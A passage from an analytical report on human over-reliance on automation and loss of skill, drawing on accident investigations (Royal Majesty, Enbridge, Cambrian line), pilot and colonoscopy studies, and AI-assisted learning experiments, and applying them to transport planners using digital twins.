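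However, the compliance figures describe drivers, not the supervisors who used the app. Supervisors confirmed each instruction in the app after giving it to the driver. If a supervisor withheld a recommendation because she thought it was wrong, the record of confirmed instructions would not show her reasoning. Although the trials are good evidence that staff can resist a system's advice, they are weak evidence about supervisors' judgement.

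San Diego's corridor management system on Interstate 15, designed to coordinate responses to congestion, was seldom activated. This may be another case of under-reliance, but serious incidents may also have been rare, or the system may have been set to respond only to the worst of them. To judge reliance, the number of activations has to be compared with the number of recommendations. In a hypothetical centre that activates its system ten times a year, staff accepted most recommendations if the software made 12, but rejected 95% if it made 200.

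Staff can also have good reason to ignore a system, or to hesitate when it reverses its advice after two minutes. The Tennessee Department of Transportation describes a corridor project on Long Island where traffic swung back and forth between two roads. Each time the system sent drivers to the emptier road, that road filled up and the other cleared.

### British signallers and automatic route setting

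British railways have used automatic route setting since the 1980s. The software uses the timetable to set each train's path through the junctions, and a signaller monitors it and can take over. A separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents conflicting routes. A poor choice by the software, such as sending a slow freight train ahead of a late express, therefore normally causes a delay rather than a collision.

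Signallers accept the software's choice by doing nothing, which is also what they do when they aren't paying attention. Counting interventions therefore can't show whether a signaller carefully agreed with the software or was complacent.

Surveys in European rail projects have asked staff for their opinions, but for *Understanding is key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson observed experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes. They sorted what the signallers did into five categories. They found that some aspects of trust were related to how often signallers intervened, and that understanding the system mattered most.

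This makes sense for a system that follows a timetable. A signaller who knows that the software will give priority to the freight train can step in beforehand, while one who knows only that the software is usually right has to wait until a delay occurs. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because signallers who intervene often may learn more about how the software behaves.

In an experiment reported in *Impact of automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson measured signallers' performance, workload and activity at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the signaller was responsible for moving every train. At the middle level, trains followed predefined paths, and at the highest, software set the routes from the timetable. A lighter workload could give signallers more time for monitoring but also less reason to look at the screen.

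Ninety minutes is long enough to see how signallers divide their time, but the software may not make a serious error in that period. The observations are therefore better evidence of routine monitoring than of what signallers do when the software is badly wrong.

### Two operators who accept 90%

Even a complete count of accepted recommendations would not show whether staff rely on a system too much. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. One operator accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the rest. A second accepts 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Both have accepted 90% of the recommendations.

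| Operator | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Second | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The first operator made no mistakes, while the second made 18. The second accepted 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, so her decisions did not depend on whether the advice was right. She would have made only 10 mistakes if she had accepted every recommendation, so deferring to the system would have improved her results, though not her colleague's.

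The problem is general. Let q be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of right ones that an operator accepts, and o the share of wrong ones that she accepts. Her acceptance rate is

a = (1 − q) × s + q × o

If 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong and operators accept 90% of all recommendations, they could be accepting anywhere from none to all of the wrong ones, as long as they accept between 89% and 100% of the correct ones. When wrong advice is rare, a small drop in the acceptance of good advice can hide a complete failure to catch bad advice. A control room's acceptance rate could stay at 90% for years while its staff went from catching every error to catching none.

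### What a log has to record

A log can distinguish the two operators only if it records what each would have done without the system. Suppose a planner writes down a diversion along a main road, then sees the digital twin's route past a school and approves that instead. She has replaced a good plan with a bad one because of the twin. If she had already chosen the school street, the twin's route would only have left her mistake uncorrected. A log that records only her approval would be the same in both cases.

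The log also has to show what she checked before deciding, such as a camera, a map or a call to the school. If she opened nothing, she can't have verified the recommendation. But she may have opened the map and still missed the school, as the students in the life-support experiment missed abnormal readings on their own screens, so a short note of what she found would be more informative than a record of her clicks.

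Finally, the log must record the outcome, based on evidence from outside the system. The gap between the radar and camera results in Tennessee shows why outside evidence is necessary. A rejected recommendation has no outcome to observe, so an agency would need experts to judge a sample of cases without knowing what the system had recommended or what the operator decided. The log must also include recommendations that nobody acted on, or it will contain almost no record of a seldom-used system.

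Even with a good log, it takes time to estimate how often an operator accepts wrong recommendations. The second operator accepted nine out of ten, but with so few cases, her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. A traffic centre might record ten wrong recommendations within months by combining several operators' logs, but a planning office that encounters one a year would need a decade.

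The Tennessee and Chicago systems already keep part of such a log. On Interstate 24, the software stores its sensor readings and speed limits every 30 seconds, so researchers can reconstruct in detail what it did. In Chicago, the app recorded the supervisors' instructions, and vehicle data showed what the drivers did next. But neither evaluation reports what the staff would have chosen before they saw the recommendation. Planners usually have time to write that down, though control room staff may not during an emergency.

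### Benefits without a measure of over-reliance

The missing data do not cancel out the benefits, because the measured results already include the effects of any over-reliance during the periods studied. If technicians on Interstate 24 missed some incidents because they relied on the speed limits, the crash totals include any crashes that resulted. Likewise, the bus passengers' waiting times include any delays that over-reliance caused.

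However, a year or two of crash data would probably not reveal a rare but serious error, or a gradual loss of skill among staff. At least some of the staff also knew the road before the system arrived, an advantage they shared with the former manual operators Bainbridge described.

The best-measured benefits also come from decisions that the system makes without an operator. The drop in crashes under automatic speed limits is a reason to automate speed limits, which the system can correct 30 seconds later. It is weak evidence of whether a person would catch a bad diversion, and the Tennessee evaluation has no results for the diversions that its system recommends.

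## Accident and failure investigations

Evaluations of working systems seldom identify when the advice was wrong, but accident investigators start from a known failure and reconstruct it from logs, recordings and interviews. Official investigations of a cruise ship, an oil pipeline and a Welsh railway describe how trained staff responded to incorrect displays and a genuine alarm. A fourth inquiry, into a transport ministry's financial modelling, is the closest of these cases to planning.

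### A ship 17 miles off course

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board, and later ran aground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. It chirped for one second and added "DR" and "SOL" to its small screen.

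The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect that the positions were no longer valid, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The map display kept showing the ship on its planned route while the ship drifted west at about half a nautical mile an hour. After about 33 hours, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

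The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had lost the satellites, both estimates used the same speed and heading data, so they agreed. Similarly, a planner who tests a digital twin's recommendation by rerunning the twin is not checking it against an independent source.

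A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, was working and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, although by then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the receivers. The chief officer's testimony may still have been sincere, since the pilots in Mosier's experiment also remembered cues that had not been there.

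More evidence of the drift appeared in the last four hours. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. He told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. Missing the drift because no alarm sounded was an omission error, while staying on course despite the lights was closer to a commission error.

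The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training, poor equipment design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have seen no need for a second source of position data.

The accident is better evidence that the officers failed to use their skills than that they had lost them. All four had learned their trade on ships without an integrated bridge system. When the ship suddenly veered, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a longer range and saw that Nantucket was less than ten miles away. He could still check the ship's position by radar once he had a reason to, but by then it was too late to turn.

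The case also bears on whether people check more carefully when mistakes have real consequences, which the laboratory experiments left open. The officers were responsible for more than a thousand lives, including their own, and had over a day to notice the error. High stakes may still help in general, but they were not enough to make these officers catch the error in time.

### A correct alarm in Michigan

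Control room staff at the pipeline company Enbridge made the opposite mistake in 2010, when they dismissed a correct alarm. Their leak-detection system was close to a digital twin. It fed live pressure and flow readings into a hydraulic model of the pipeline and raised an alarm when measured oil volumes did not match the model's estimates.

According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), a pipe near Marshall, Michigan, split at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, during a planned shutdown. A leak alarm went off within about five minutes. The analyst responsible for the model attributed it to column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that can look like a leak in the data. The alarm then cleared, as these alarms do when oil stops flowing.

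The next morning, staff restarted the pipeline twice and pumped for about an hour and a half in total. The restarts released 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped. During the first restart, oil entered the pipeline at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague that either the pipe had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

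A second analyst called the alarm false, because the model was unreliable when there was vapour in the pipe. The vapour theory therefore explained the alarm and gave staff a reason to ignore it. They could have tested the theory against the terrain, since vapour usually collects where a pipeline changes elevation and the land around Marshall is fairly flat.

An operator on the third shift reviewed the pressure records and noticed a large drop at Marshall during the shutdown, but a regional manager doubted that the pipe had burst, partly because nobody had phoned to report oil, and agreed to another restart. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening. Staff were preparing to start the pipeline for a third time when a gas company worker rang to report oil in a creek, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

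The NTSB attributed the delay to inadequate training of control room staff and also criticised the procedures and teamwork. Its statement of probable cause does not mention overreliance on automation. The analyst had become the team's leader in practice, because the supervisor and shift leads accepted his explanation without looking for another. The same could happen in a planning office where only one person understands the digital twin. That person may confidently explain a strange result, and nobody else would be able to judge the explanation.

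The staff dismissed a correct alarm, which is under-reliance, but they had some reason to. One analyst said that vapour accounted for about three of the five calls on a typical shift. On this line, however, records showed only three such alarms in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, so the system's general reputation was a poor guide to its reliability on this stretch of pipe.

The model also no longer matched the pipeline. Staff had closed valves at one pumping station for an inspection, but the model still used pressure readings from behind them. An analyst corrected this only around the end of the first restart. By then the mismatch had produced extra signs of vapour, which made a real leak easier to explain away.

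In 1991, Enbridge staff blamed vapour and instrument error for alarms in Minnesota and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. The company then required staff to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. In 2010, however, a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time.

### Speed limits that never reached the trains

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a control centre radios each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, so there are no lineside signals. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits applied near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the limits disappeared.

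Late on 19 October, the signalling computer restarted automatically, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The temporary speed limits were missing from the data it reloaded. The signallers' screen nevertheless showed them as loaded, so the signallers let trains run as usual. The next morning, three trains ran over the line and no one reported a problem. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, without an accident. Its driver reported a fault with the information on the cab display, and a technician then discovered that the trains were not receiving the limits.

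The signallers could not have found the error by looking at their screen more carefully. The designers meant the screen to be an independent check that the computer had loaded the limits, but the same software fault affected both the loading and the screen. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, the chance of finding the error (d) was practically zero. RAIB addressed its recommendations to the infrastructure owner and the manufacturer, and asked the manufacturer for a technical solution so that signallers would no longer have to verify the limits.

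The signallers' screen worked like a small digital twin because it showed which limits the computer recorded as in force on the real railway. It was accurate until the restart, after which the limits in force changed but the screen still showed the old ones.

A transport twin can drift from its road network in the same way. Suppose contractors close a lane a week early, but the twin takes its closures from the original schedule. The planner's map does not change, and the twin forecasts traffic as if the lane were open. Reopening the twin gives the same forecast. To find the error, somebody has to look at the street or hear from a person who has, as the control centre heard from the driver.

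The comparison is inexact because the signallers' screen did not forecast or recommend anything, and it became wrong all at once, while a twin's calibration may go out of date gradually. A live twin also receives traffic counts, which might reveal a closed lane when the measured flows no longer fit the forecast. But counts would not reveal a missing speed limit on an empty road, or a new school entrance.

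### The West Coast franchise

In 2012 the UK Department for Transport ran a competition for the right to operate trains on the West Coast main line. The transport secretary cancelled it on 3 October after the department discovered serious technical flaws in how officials had run it. Sam Laidlaw, a company chief executive who was also a non-executive director of the department, led an inquiry.

One flaw concerned the capital that bidders had to commit to the franchise. The department estimated this amount with a "GDP Resilience Model", which linked a train operator's revenue to the economy through an elasticity, the percentage change in revenue for each 1% change in GDP per head. The appendices to *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report* give an elasticity of 1.4 for the model and 1.8 for adjusting bids for risk. If GDP per head fell 5% short of the forecast, revenue would be about 7% lower with an elasticity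 of 1.4 and 9% lower with 1.8. For a hypothetical operator with revenue of £1 billion a year, the difference is £20 million.

The franchise agreement used a third figure, 1.25, which the appendices relate to the model's 1.4, so a difference between figures is not necessarily a mistake. But a senior official who saw only the final capital requirement could not have known which elasticity was used to calculate it, or whether it was the right one.

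The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists the inquiry's initial findings. The department had asked the two final bidders for too little capital and set the amounts inconsistently. It had ignored its own published guidance and given bidders too little information. Roles were unclear, staff were stretched, and governance and quality assurance were weak.

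These findings show an error in the modelling, but not that officials trusted a model too much. Showing that would require evidence that officials used the figures despite having reason to doubt them, or skipped a check because they believed the model. The inconsistency suggests a different explanation, because officials who simply obeyed a model would probably have treated both bidders alike, even if wrongly.

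Unlike the ship's officers, they also had no long record of success to make them complacent. According to Mondaq's *Intercity West Coast Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*, this was the first competition to use the new way of sharing financial risk.

Lack of staff and time is a more direct explanation. Odell and Pickard (2012), in *West coast report finds damning flaws*, report that Laidlaw's initial findings described heavy cuts to staff and budgets, made worse by rushed policymaking. An overstretched team may fail to check even a figure it distrusts, and when roles are unclear, each team can assume another has checked. Warning people not to trust models would solve neither problem, but the review rules that followed the failure at least require somebody to check.

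An investigator could wrongly blame automation bias for a bad decision made with a digital twin. For example, a city might approve a bad diversion because its only modeller was on leave and the council wanted an answer by Friday. Recording the cause as automation bias would point the city towards the wrong remedy.

### Hindsight and the meaning of complacency

Because investigators know how an accident ended, hindsight bias can make the signals that mattered seem more obvious than they were at the time. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) retells the Royal Majesty's voyage from the crew's point of view to avoid this bias.

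They distinguish between information that was available and information that a busy person could realistically notice. The letters "DR" were about a sixth the size of the coordinates beside them, on a receiver behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. The one-second chirp came around the time of departure, when the crew was busy. The officers also knew from experience what a lost satellite signal looked like. Until the company moved the antenna in February 1995, brief losses had made the map jump around the screen and set off an alarm. On this voyage the map was steady, so they had no reason to think anything was wrong.

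Investigators of a bad diversion would face the same problem. After a child is hurt, the school stands out on the map, but it may have been one symbol among hundreds to the planner who approved the route.

Lützhöft and Dekker also accuse the NTSB of citing research on how equipment shapes behaviour and then blaming the officers for not trying hard enough. This is only partly fair, because the NTSB included design and training in the probable cause and concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had suited its users.

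The crew's point of view also explains why they didn't notice the letters, but it explains less well why the second officer reported a buoy he knew he had not seen. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that he may have meant only that the ship had reached the buoy's position. If so, he trusted the map more than the view from the bridge, which is close to what the NTSB meant by overreliance.

Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object more broadly that the word "complacency" can rename an outcome instead of explaining it. Merritt and colleagues point out the same circularity, which leaves investigators with no remedy except to tell people to be more careful.

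Investigators, like researchers who track people's eyes, can sometimes find evidence of complacency that does not depend on the outcome. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted every position from one receiver, which would have been a poor check even if the ship had reached Boston safely. "Complacency" is therefore a reasonable description of what they did, but it doesn't explain why they did it. To explain that, the NTSB had to look at the receiver's good record, the quiet alarm and the lack of training. The term would not correctly describe the signallers on the Cambrian line, because they checked their screen and it showed wrong information.

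### Failures without a comparison

These investigations show that people in real jobs sometimes follow a wrong display despite other evidence, or explain away a correct alarm. They show how this happens in more detail than most experiments do, but not how often, because investigators do not study the voyages that went well.

Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators find that officers failed to cross-check their position in 80% of groundings. If officers also fail to cross-check on 80% of all voyages, the omission is not associated with groundings. If they fail to do so on only 20% of voyages, those voyages are 16 times as likely as the others to end in a grounding. The accident reports would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to observe ordinary voyages to find out which is true.

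Investigators also cannot repeat the voyage without the automation. Ships ran aground long before GPS. According to the NTSB, the ship classification society DNV became involved in bridge design in the early 1970s because human error was causing so many groundings and collisions. The Royal Majesty's officers might have stayed on course with older methods, but over many voyages, crews without GPS could still have had more accidents. Finding out whether they would have would require a comparison with an unaided group, like the one in the flight simulator experiment.

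Sudden, visible failures are also more likely to be investigated. Investigators arrive within days of a cruise ship running aground or oil covering a creek, and a cancelled national contract leads to an inquiry. A diversion that adds three minutes to every bus journey, or makes a school crossing slightly more dangerous, will probably lead to neither. A lack of official reports about digital twins misleading planners would therefore be weak evidence that planners aren't being misled.

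## Measurements of skill after a period of reliance

The officers of the Royal Majesty could still find their position by radar once they had a reason to, so the grounding is poor evidence of whether years of using GPS had weakened that skill. To find out, researchers have to take a system away from people who have relied on it and test what they can do without it. The few who have done this tested students, pilots and doctors rather than transport planners.

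### Flight plans with and without an app

The closest test to a planner's work is an experiment at Iowa State University. In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) set out to identify the mental skills that flight planning requires and measure how they fade. Six pilots Volz interviewed expected calculation and estimation to be vulnerable. They explained that a good pilot roughly estimates the fuel for a flight and compares the estimate with the computer's figure.

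Volz then taught students with no flight-planning experience to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with an E6-B, a circular slide rule for pilots. Each student had to answer every question on a practice test correctly before starting. They then completed five six-question trials, two weeks apart. All three groups used the slide rule in the first and last trials. In the three middle trials, one group continued with the slide rule, another used an app, and the third alternated between the two. Of the 59 students who began, 46 finished.

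| Group | Students | Correct in first trial | Correct in last trial | Change | Time since last calculation by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 points | 2 weeks |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 points | 4 weeks |
| App | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 points | 8 weeks |

The app group lost the equivalent of about 2.4 correct answers out of six, twice as many as the group that worked by hand (p = 0.045). The alternating group did not differ significantly from either. It declined almost as much as the app group, but it had started higher, so it finished almost level with the group that worked by hand. With only 12 students, the experiment was too small to show whether alternating protects a skill.

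The main result is also fragile. In the last trial, the app group scored 13 points below the group that worked by hand, but the standard error was about nine points, so chance could explain the gap. The difference in decline between the groups is statistically significant partly because the app group started seven points ahead.

Volz had no group that did nothing for eight weeks, so the experiment doesn't show that using an aid damages a skill more than lack of practice does. This distinction may not matter much to a planning office, since its planners stop practising because the digital twin does the calculations.

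The group that worked by hand lost 20 points between the first two trials and then stayed about level. One perfect practice test was probably not enough for the students to learn the method firmly. Experienced planners would presumably forget more slowly than students who had just learned to use a slide rule.

### Pilots who could steer but lost their place

Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

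The 16 pilots still steered well. Without the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments during arrival, although only two of them said they ever practised flying this way.

Casner and colleagues then took away the navigation computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot got through the exercise without a significant error.

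The pilots who made these mistakes no longer consulted the chart, worked out where they were or decided what had to happen next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told the news service Inside Science.

The planning skill at risk is closer to the pilots' navigation than to their steering, which has almost no equivalent in planning. The planner has to follow diverted traffic in her head and work out which junction it will reach next. If she loses this skill, she may still be quick at drawing a diversion on a screen, which could make her seem fully competent.

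The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then gave the pilots false instrument readings. When the altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots said there was a problem, but only 11 checked another altimeter. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A planner could likewise say in a meeting that a forecast looks odd and still approve the plan.

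Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that navigated by beacon every week, so they inferred a loss from the pilots' recollection that they had once trained thoroughly. Mengelkoch and colleagues had a baseline in their 1971 experiment, in which they trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

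Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow along while the automation works. In their experiment, pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). But the researchers measured both in the same simulator session, so distraction that day, rather than lost skill, could explain the correlation.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

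The best-known evidence that AI can weaken expert performance is a Polish study of experienced doctors, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. During a trial at these centres, the AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors worked without it after they had become used to it.

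The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

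The centres also became busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested this extra workload as a possible explanation for the fall in detection rates (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly due to luck.

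Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a hint that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing doctors using it with unaided doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower detection, with or without AI.

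Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. If so, they still had the skill but used it less carefully. Similarly, a planner who relies on the digital twin for most plans might bring the same relaxed attention to a small scheme that the twin does not cover.

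A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require a laboratory test. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

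This does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of practice in the third phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden any harm.

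Pedersen and colleagues propose that de-skilling may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI, so doctors also worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline over three years. The doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, but the finding makes the Polish result harder to generalise from. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal, meaning evidence that raises a hypothesis without establishing it.

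### An accounting firm without its software

An office may not notice that its staff have lost a skill until it changes its software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on a program's automated functions. When the firm replaced the program with a less automated one, no one there, including the accountants, could carry out a particular accounting process. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case, possibly the same one, at an IT service firm whose managers had withdrawn software that kept the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment.

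The researchers used the accounting case to build a model of how skill disappears. As staff rely more on the software, they and their organisation become complacent. Staff then pay less attention to what the software does, do less to maintain their competence and examine the results less closely. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The less the accountants understand, the more they need the software, much as a planner who finds fewer errors has less reason to check.

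The firm was worse off than a hospital with one doctor out of practice, because no colleague could take over. If all five planners in an office adopt a digital twin in the same year, they will get out of practice together, and asking a colleague for a second opinion would be a weak safeguard.

The researchers chose a firm that had already lost the skill, so the case cannot show how often such a loss happens. Their definition of skill erosion also includes knowledge that people never develop. Some of the firm's accountants may have forgotten the process, and others may have joined too late to learn it.

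### Skills that people never acquire

Someone who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, while someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, predicted that learners with an AI assistant might perform better than others while they had it and worse once they lost it, in which case good results during training would hide how little they had learned.

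*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several later experiments that test this idea. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked professional software engineers to learn a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI help did not finish the work significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer who had used AI would rank below about 77% of those who had not.

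In an experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Fan and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 117 participants ChatGPT for an essay task. ChatGPT improved these participants' essays, but they gained no more knowledge than the others.

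How people used the AI may explain the conflicting results. Engineers who handed their work to it tended to learn less than those who stayed engaged. Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains among people who asked the AI for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm occurred mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

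However, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to AI and then let people use it as they liked, as did Contractor and Reyes. People who ask for explanations may be keener learners who would have done well anyway. A firmer test would assign some participants to ask for explanations and others to ask for solutions.

A digital twin that recommends a diversion gives a new planner the solution before she asks for anything. She could still learn from it by asking why the second-best route ranked lower, or by changing an assumption and watching the result. But many twins, unlike an AI assistant that answers in sentences, can't explain a result, and a planner with twenty approvals to finish has little reason to experiment.

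These experiments involve programming, writing and similar tasks over short periods. A planner learns the job over several years, from colleagues and site visits as well as software, so a lower quiz score after one session may not predict what she will know in her fifth year.

### Whether people notice their own decline

Macnamara and colleagues argue that experts may not realise that they are losing a skill. Someone who gives up a task knows that they are out of practice, but a surgeon who operates with AI assistance keeps getting good results and may take them as proof that their own judgement is still sharp. Similarly, a planner who approves 50 sound diversions a year could count each one as practice, although the twin did the work that would have maintained her skill.

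Learners may also be overconfident because of what Macnamara and colleagues call an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people think they have considered every possibility when they have seen only those the AI offered. A planner who has only ever chosen from three diversions suggested by a digital twin might believe she has compared all the alternatives.

Macnamara and colleagues present this as theory, not as an experimental result. The accounting case gives it some support, since Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that neither workers nor managers may acknowledge the erosion of skill. Volz's results suggest that people notice something once the aid is gone, a warning that a planner who never works without the twin would not get. When the app group returned to the slide rule, its average workload rating rose from 4.4 to 5.7 on a 20-point scale, while the group that had always worked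 by hand found the task no harder than before.

Volz did not ask the students to predict their scores, which would have been a more direct test. An agency could ask its planners how many faults they expect to find in a set of plans without using the twin, then count how many they find. If the agency only asks whether they have kept their skills, it may learn more about their confidence than their ability.

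### Whether the lost skills still matter

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Drivers with automatic gearboxes do not need to know how to change gear. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that maintaining irrelevant skills takes time away from learning new ones. Planners with a digital twin have new skills to learn, such as setting up a scenario and interpreting a range of forecasts. Macnamara and colleagues accept that if AI became nearly perfect at a task in all circumstances, people might not need to keep the skill. They expect that medicine will still need human experts because new diseases and unusual injuries will keep appearing.

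Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, argues that erosion becomes a problem when people remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough. By this more practical test, a planner who signs off a diversion must be able to judge it, but doesn't need to repeat the twin's calculations by hand.

People may learn a skill they need by practising one they don't. Pilots can do without a slide rule, and those Volz interviewed preferred to leave exact calculations to a computer. But they considered it vital to learn the manual method first, because it teaches them to estimate and to notice when an answer looks wrong. If they are right, an agency could drop an obsolete exercise and discover years later that it had been training its planners' judgement. Volz's experiment did not test this, since it scored exact answers and not rough estimates. There may also be quicker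 ways to learn to estimate.

### Comparison groups and recovery

Except for the student experiment, these measurements lack a comparison group that would separate the effect of the system from other changes.

| Study | People tested | Measured before reliance? | Group that never used the system? | Result without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volz | 46 students | Yes | Yes | The app group declined twice as much as the group that worked by hand |
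| Casner and colleagues | 16 airline pilots | No | No | Steering mostly intact, navigation and diagnosis weaker |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Yes | No | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | Yes | No | No significant change |

To see why a comparison city matters, suppose planners in one city find 80% of the faults in a set of test plans before they get a digital twin and 68% two years later. In a similar city without a twin, the figure falls from 78% to 73% over the same period, perhaps because both cities cut their training budgets. If the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the twin accounts for seven points of the 12-point fall, but a researcher who studied only the first city would attribute all 12 to the twin.

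Even a real loss may be reversible. The pilots' steering was only rusty, and the Norwegian results are consistent with doctors recovering soon after they stop using AI. But practice doesn't always help. Volz's students who worked by hand every two weeks never regained their first score, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling readings did no better with the false instruments than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

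Planners usually have more time to recover than pilots do. A planner could look up a forgotten formula in the week before a council meeting, but she could not regain years of familiarity with a neighbourhood that quickly.

### The planning skills that would have to survive

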